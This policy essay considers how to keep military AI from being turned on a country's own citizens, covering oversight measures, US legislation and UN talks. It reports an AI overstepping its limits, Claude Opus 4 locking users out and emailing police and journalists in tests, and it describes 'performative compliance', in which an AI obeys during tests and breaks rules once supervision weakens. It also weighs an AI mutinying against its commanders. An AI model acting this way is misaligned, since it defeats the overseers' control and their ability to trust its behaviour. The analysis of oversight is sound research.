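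All this assumes that engineers can make an AI follow the law reliably. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts that the law could impose duties on AI without making it a legal person, but doubts that anyone can yet make compliance last. She warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent follows the law during tests and breaks it once supervision weakens. The same concern applies to an AI that is given a fixed list of forbidden acts or required to wait for a judge.

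The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars of law, computer science and related fields, and does not present their views as a consensus. Law-following AI is still a research programme, and no defence ministry could simply buy a law-following system.

### Refusing an order and resisting a commander

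An AI ordered to track protesters can refuse by telling the commander that it won't and doing nothing more. It could go much further by deleting the location data, locking the commander out of the system, warning newspapers or disabling other weapons. Few authors defend giving a military AI that kind of freedom. O'Keefe and colleagues ask only that it refuse illegal acts.

The main reason to let the AI refuse orders but not act against its commanders is that its mistakes would do less harm. Suppose it receives 100,000 lawful orders a year and mistakes one in 10,000 for part of a coup. An AI that can only refuse would cause ten unjustified delays a year, some of which could be dangerous in a war, while one that can also act against its commanders would mutiny ten times. An enemy could try to provoke a mutiny by giving the AI forged evidence that the president had seized power.

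In tests, language models have already done more than refuse. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that when testers gave Claude Opus 4 the tools and told it to take initiative, it sometimes responded to apparent crimes by locking users out of computer systems or emailing journalists and the police. The company's 2026 constitution lets Claude object openly but tells it not to sabotage work or deceive the people who oversee it. For now, it also largely rules out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission.

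Thompson's conduct at My Lai is the best argument against such a strict limit. Besides refusing to take part, he threatened to have his crew fire on American soldiers, and people are alive because of it. But he could see the bodies from his helicopter, and he risked his life and career on being right. An AI that received reports of the same events through a data link would have much less reason to be sure.

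A government with honest intentions can still act if the AI wrongly refuses a lawful order, because the commander can have people carry it out instead. If the order is unlawful, the commander will have to persuade those people, and some may refuse as well. This only works if the country keeps enough soldiers and police to do the work without the AI.

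## What oversight would have to do

By the time soldiers have to decide whether to obey, a government has usually chosen its targets and given the order. Oversight has to work earlier, when a system built for foreign enemies first starts to cover people at home. This can happen because officials widen the definition of the enemy, because someone reuses data or tools, or because a leader orders it. The system could also do this unprompted if it infers from its goal that people at home are the next threat.

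Engineers can block the system's own inferences and the reuse of data fairly well, because both happen in software. A widening definition is easy to miss because each step looks small. Somebody therefore has to review the whole mandate regularly. A leader's order is the hardest to block, because leaders can often rewrite the rule that forbids it. Overseers may then have to settle for finding out quickly and reversing the change.

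### Seven measures

Most of the measures below already exist somewhere in American law or military practice, though no publicly known military AI system has all seven.

A written scope lists the targets the system may act on, the places where it may operate and the data it may read. Anything else is forbidden, and software has to enforce this by rejecting the request. "Threats to the country" would be too vague an entry, but "launchers of this type inside these coordinates" would do. The 2001 US law that authorised force against those behind the 11 September attacks had a much looser scope. It named no groups or countries, and presidents have since used it against organisations such as Somalia's al-Shabaab, which did not exist in 2001.

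Foreign and domestic data should be in separate stores, with different agencies holding the keys. A system that looks for foreign threats then can't look up a citizen, even if it infers that its goal requires it. Messages between a foreigner and a citizen are harder to separate. One solution is to hide the citizen's name until an analyst gives a specific reason to see it, as the NSA does in many of its reports. Separation can also make threats easier to miss. Two of the September 2001 hijackers went unnoticed partly because agencies failed to share information. Agencies therefore need a quick way to pass on a specific fact without opening the whole store.

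An AI defence system's authority to act should expire unless legislators renew it. The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force has no end date, so its opponents would need a majority in both houses of Congress to repeal it, and two thirds to override a veto. If it had lapsed every two years, its supporters would have needed a majority to renew it. Expiry works only if the activity stops, but surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has continued since that section expired. Engineers can make expiry more reliable by giving the system access keys that stop working on a set date.

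Any widening of the scope should need a second approval from someone the chain of command can't promote, sack or overrule. A judge is the obvious choice. American law already has a version of this that allows for emergencies. Under FISA, the 1978 surveillance law, the attorney general can start surveillance at once but must apply to the court within seven days. If the court refuses, the government generally can't use what it collected. But the judges usually hear only the government's side, and they approve nearly all applications, sometimes after demanding changes.

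For each target, the system should record who asked for it, the reason, the data the system used and who approved it. The operator must not be able to alter this record. One well-known method gives every entry a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing a word in an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. If the system sends its newest fingerprint to an inspector each evening, the inspector can tell whether anyone has since rewritten an earlier entry. The method can't detect a false reason. It also can't detect an action that nobody logged, so the system should be unable to act until the log has accepted an entry for that action.

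The inspector could check a random sample of the log instead of reading every entry. If 3% of 10,000 entries are improper, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But if an official misused the system only ten times, perhaps to follow political opponents, a sample of that size would have less than a 10% chance of including any of those entries. The inspector therefore also needs to search the log for particular kinds of target, such as politicians, journalists and anyone living in the country.

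Testers should check the system before it enters service and after every update. They can add invented citizens to the practice data, including protesters and a journalist who phones militants, and count how many the system proposes as targets. They should keep these cases secret from the supplier, who could otherwise train the system to pass.

Finally, someone whom the system doesn't serve should hold an off switch. An officer who needs the system to win a battle has a reason to leave it running, and so does a president who uses it to watch opponents. The switch could control only the functions that affect people at home and leave missile defence alone. This would help meet the usual objection, that an enemy could steal the switch, because the enemy would gain little from it. Armed forces already work under similar controls. Since the 1960s many American nuclear weapons have had coded locks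 that the troops guarding them can't open on their own.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an AI system has a mandate to find members of an armed group that attacks ships abroad. At home, a campaign group with 3,000 members is blocking a port to protest against arms exports. Two of its members have exchanged messages with the armed group. A defence official asks the system to add the whole campaign group to its targets.

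1. The software checks the written scope, which names the armed group and a stretch of sea. The campaign group isn't on the list, so the request fails.
2. The log records the official's name, request and reason. The inspector gets an alert because the request concerns people at home.
3. The official tries to look up the members himself. The system holds only foreign data, which includes the two members' messages but nothing about the other 2,998.
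4. The official asks a judge to widen the scope. The judge asks what connects each member with the armed group, and the official has an answer for only two. The judge lets the police investigate those two for 90 days and refuses the rest.
5. After 90 days, the police have found that one of them sent the armed group money, and that the other is a student who was interviewing its members for a thesis. The judge renews the authority for the first. The authority for the student lapses, and the police delete her data.
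6. Meanwhile the supplier has updated the system. Testers discover that the new version treats anyone who shares the armed group's videos as a member, which would bring in hundreds of people at home. They hold the update back.
7. A minister who is angry with the judge orders staff to copy data on all 3,000 members into the system anyway. The inspector sees the new entries, finds no judge's approval and switches off the functions that affect people at home. The search for attackers at sea continues.

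The arrangement is most likely to fail at the last step. The minister could dismiss the inspector, or buy the members' location data and use a different program. The measures don't make this impossible, but with them in place he would have to do several things that other people could notice, rather than give a single instruction.

The table shows how the measures would work against each route.

| Measure | Definition widens | Data or tools reused | Leader orders it | System infers it |
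|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written scope | Blocks, if it names targets | Blocks unlisted uses | Weak, if the leader can rewrite it | Blocks, if software enforces it |
| Separate data | Little effect | Blocks | Delays | Blocks |
| Expiry | Reverses, if nobody renews it | Reverses | Reverses, if the legislature refuses to renew | Limits how long it lasts |
| Second approval | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks, if the judge is independent | Blocks, if the system can't act without it |
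| Protected records | Detect | Detect | Detect | Detect |
| Testing | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Detects, often before use |
| Outside off switch | Stops | Stops | Stops, if the leader can't take it over | Stops |

Technical measures are strongest against dangers that come from the system's own inferences, which is encouraging because there are no past cases to learn from. Measures against a leader nearly all depend on whether some other person or institution can stay independent, which better engineering can't ensure.

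### What the president's memorandum requires

NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in national security that President Trump signed in June 2026, contains parts of this scheme. It says agencies must not use AI to censor free speech or "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". It also calls for rigorous testing and defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

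The surveillance clause adds little to existing law, because unlawful surveillance was already prohibited and whether surveillance is "unauthorized" depends on who may authorise it. The clause wouldn't clearly stop an agency from buying location data on everyone at a protest, because government lawyers regard such purchases as legal. The privacy group EPIC writes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. That is a little harsh, since the memorandum keeps commanders answerable for Americans' privacy, which gives an inspector somebody to question. But like most presidential memoranda, it creates no right that a citizen could enforce in court.

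NSPM-11 also revoked President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its accompanying guidance. That guidance listed forbidden uses of AI, including tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights and removing human control from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The public text of NSPM-11 has no such list. It orders a classified annex, which might contain one, but a secret prohibition is of little use to a journalist or junior officer who wants to know whether an order breaks it.

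The memorandum is much more specific about contracts. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

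These rules address the real danger that a supplier could switch off a country's defences during a war. They could also threaten contract terms like the two that Anthropic refused to drop, if officials regard such terms as a way to prevent use. NSPM-11 denies suppliers the power to shut a system off and doesn't give that power to a court or any other outsider. It sets a time limit on exceptions for companies but no date on which an AI system's own authority would end.

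### What Congress is considering

A law would be more durable than a memorandum because a president can't withdraw it alone. The most detailed proposal is the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which the committee sent to the full Senate in June. The bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require weapons and other AI to let commanders "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

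The Senate bill covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as the autonomous weapons covered by the Pentagon's directive, so software that only proposes targets would also need a review before the Pentagon began to develop it. Systems would have to keep records of how they selected targets, the logic behind each decision and what the operator did, so that investigators could check an attack afterwards. Operators would need a way to shut down a system that behaved illegally, and could report concerns without fear of reprisal. They would also have to practise identifying targets by hand.

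The bill's wording leaves room for exceptions, however. The record-keeping and supervision rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the power to intervene applies only "when appropriate given system design". A designer could therefore build a system that makes intervention difficult and then argue that intervention isn't appropriate. The bill also makes it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable.

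The bill sorts AI into two levels of risk. A weapon belongs in the higher level if its failure could endanger people. Other AI belongs there if it uses personal data protected by the Privacy Act or by health-privacy rules, or if its failure would severely damage a mission. A program that searched Americans' files would probably qualify. A program that proposed targets abroad would qualify only if its failure would severely damage the mission, since the definition doesn't mention civilian deaths. Even at the higher level, the reviewers would be senior Pentagon officials, who are not independent of the chain of command.

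Another section of the bill would require the Pentagon to issue binding standards for AI agents by 15 December 2027. These would set out what each agent may do, which data and systems it may use, and how somebody can change or revoke those permissions. The Pentagon would also have to monitor agents continuously and be ready to contain any that acted without authority. This comes close to a written scope enforced by software. But the bill treats it mainly as a matter of computer security, so the standards might prevent an agent from reading the wrong database without addressing whether the Pentagon should have that database.

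The House bill would instead set up a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. It would also create a framework for getting new models into use faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. Incident reports would help testers learn from malfunctions. They would be less useful against scope creep, because a system that profiles protesters on a minister's orders is working as intended, and people may not think of it as an incident. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees the House as friendlier to industry and the Senate as sometimes more rigid.

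Senator Elissa Slotkin, a former CIA analyst, has proposed a more direct bill, the AI Guardrails Act. It would restrict three uses of AI by the Pentagon: killing without human authorisation, mass surveillance of Americans and launching nuclear weapons. Such short prohibitions are easier to test and harder to misread than "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the bill also allows waivers, which make sense for a ship under missile attack but much less sense for surveillance at home, where the person who wants to break the rule may be the one who can waive it. A waiver that needed a judge's signature and lapsed after 30 days would be safer than one a defence secretary could sign alone.

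None of this was law in early December 2026. The Senate failed to open debate on its version of the bill on 14 July, and the House passed its own on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. Leaders of both houses have since been negotiating a combined text in private. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* at the start of December that they might release it within days, but that report was about export controls and did not mention the limits on military AI.

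Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so some version will probably become law, but individual sections are less likely to survive. In 2025 the chip maker Nvidia, with the White House's support, got a measure on AI chips removed from the bill during the negotiations. In July, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) judged in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the steps then before Congress would still leave important gaps in the protection of civilians.

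### Who would do the overseeing

Congress has the strongest powers, because it can refuse money, demand documents and change the law. But secrecy can leave its members almost unable to use them. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller attended a secret briefing on the NSA's surveillance without court approval. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney, he said that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate the programme because he wasn't allowed to consult his staff. He locked a copy of the letter away, and the public learned of the surveillance from a newspaper more than two years later.

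A senator who received a similar briefing on a targeting model today would find it harder still. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on such questions. Information from suppliers may also become harder to get. In November 2026 an executive order directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that summarises press reports. An employee might well say less if the White House knew about the conversation, even though the order doesn't forbid contractors to answer.

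Oversight also depends on party loyalty, because a Congress run by the president's party has less reason to embarrass him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in the November elections and that incoming committee chairs have promised investigations of AI companies and surveillance. Oversight may therefore become more vigorous in January. But safeguards that depend on an election result are unreliable, which is one reason to have records and expiry dates that apply whoever is in power.

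Courts are more independent, but someone has to bring them a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't show that the government would intercept their messages. They couldn't show this because the list of targets was secret. A person flagged by a secret AI system would have the same problem. The government can also argue that evidence would reveal state secrets and ask a judge to exclude it, or sometimes to dismiss the whole case.

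Judges can act quickly when the facts are public. In 2025 a judge temporarily blocked the use of troops in Portland about a week after the president announced it. Judges are slower with technical evidence, and few know how to question a model's error rate. A court could appoint its own expert with a security clearance to ask how many of the system's earlier flags turned out to be right.

An inspector general, who investigates a department from inside, can see much of what a court can't, but is easier to remove than a judge. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. That September a judge ruled that he had broken a law requiring him to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons, but she didn't reinstate them. The law also lets the defence secretary stop a Pentagon investigation that involves operations or intelligence, as long as Congress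 is told. The Pentagon inspector general's office still has some independence. In December 2025 it published a report criticising the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, for sending details of a planned strike from his personal phone.

The Pentagon also has an independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 because the services had been too lenient with their own weapons, and its director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. The office is the natural place to run the tests with invented citizens. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half, to 46. He said this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year.

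Those 46 people would have a great deal to test. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for fiscal year 2027. If only a tenth of that paid for systems that need independent testing, each person would be responsible for more than $2 billion worth. The office would also have to retest AI models whenever their makers updated them, whereas ordinary weapons take years to change. Each service's own testers could do some of this work, but they work for the service that wants the system.

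None of these bodies is good at everything, so it matters that they can share information. Pressure from a court, yearly public counts and a law that was due to expire helped reduce the number of FBI searches for Americans. An AI system could be overseen in the same way if an inspector held the log, a court reviewed any expansion of the system's scope, and Congress received a yearly count of the people inside the country whom the system had examined. The count would have to be public so that members of Congress could campaign on it.

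### The UN talks and use at home

International rules might make up for a weak national legislature. The main talks on such rules take place under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026.

The 128 member countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to Banner and Backbone. The chairman had proposed two years of negotiations on a binding agreement, but some governments rejected the word "negotiate", so the outcome may carry no legal obligations. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but every member has to agree to a decision, and Russia obstructed the talks. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's reporting, says China expressed support for a new agreement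 or openness to one.

The United States had proposed five more years of work towards non-binding rules. It argued in a paper that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that governments could adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes, according to a Bulgarian report on Newsweek's coverage. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. This may be true of some weapons, but it is a reason to allow those weapons and doesn't explain why rules on the others should be non-binding.

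Even a binding agreement might not protect people from their own government. The convention originally covered wars between countries. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars for countries that accept the change, but expressly excluded riots and other internal disturbances. The new instrument could have a wider scope, but the Geneva mandate, as the press has described it, does not guarantee one.

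A rule that restricts a weapon in war may not restrict its use at home. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it on rioters. A treaty could similarly forbid an army to use autonomous drones against enemy soldiers but leave the interior ministry free to use them against a crowd. Human rights law applies at home and generally allows the state to kill only when strictly necessary to protect life. But it has no specific rules for autonomous weapons, and many countries, including the United States and China, have not accepted the jurisdiction of any international human rights court.

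The UN talks could still help indirectly. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. If armies couldn't buy such weapons for use abroad, a leader would have none to use against protesters. The talks wouldn't cover surveillance or lists of suspects, because neither is a weapon.

### Whether limits cost too much speed

The best objection to all these measures is that a rival may not adopt them. If American officers have to wait for a judge, a tester and an inspector while Chinese officers don't, the United States could lose a war and with it the freedoms the measures were meant to protect. The White House makes a milder version of this case. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), says that NSPM-11 will speed up the use of AI "to meet surging demand". In the memorandum itself, the White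 House blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy".

Most of the measures would hardly affect the speed of fighting, because they apply when someone changes what the system may do. Suppose a system makes 5,000 decisions a day within its scope, and a judge takes three days over each of 30 requests a year to widen that scope. The reviews would delay those 30 requests but none of the roughly 1.8 million ordinary decisions the system makes in a year. A ship's air defence would fire as fast as before. Logging would add little delay, because a computer can write an entry in a fraction of a second.

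Three days could be too long to wait during an attack at home. The seven-day rule in FISA deals with this by letting officials act first and justify themselves afterwards. A leader could abuse the rule by calling everything an emergency, so the yearly count should include emergency additions and show how many the judges later rejected.

The objection is most convincing for testing. If a supplier releases a new model every three months and full tests take six weeks, the armed forces will spend almost half their time using a model one version behind. That could matter in cyber defence, where an attacker with the newer model may find weaknesses first. But six weeks is only 12 days longer than the 30 days that Hegseth's strategy allows for getting a new model into use. The Pentagon could also spend one week testing a program that blocks malicious software and keep the full tests for programs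 that select people.

Keeping data separate also makes defence harder, since foreign agents and hackers do work inside the country. The government can reduce this problem by hiring more judges and security-cleared lawyers, so that a request based on a specific fact takes only hours. The FBI asked for a court's permission before it removed Chinese malware from American routers, and the operation still worked.

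Limits on what a government may do to its own people generally give a rival very little advantage. For example, a Chinese commander gains nothing when an American agency has to go to a judge before profiling a protest in Ohio.
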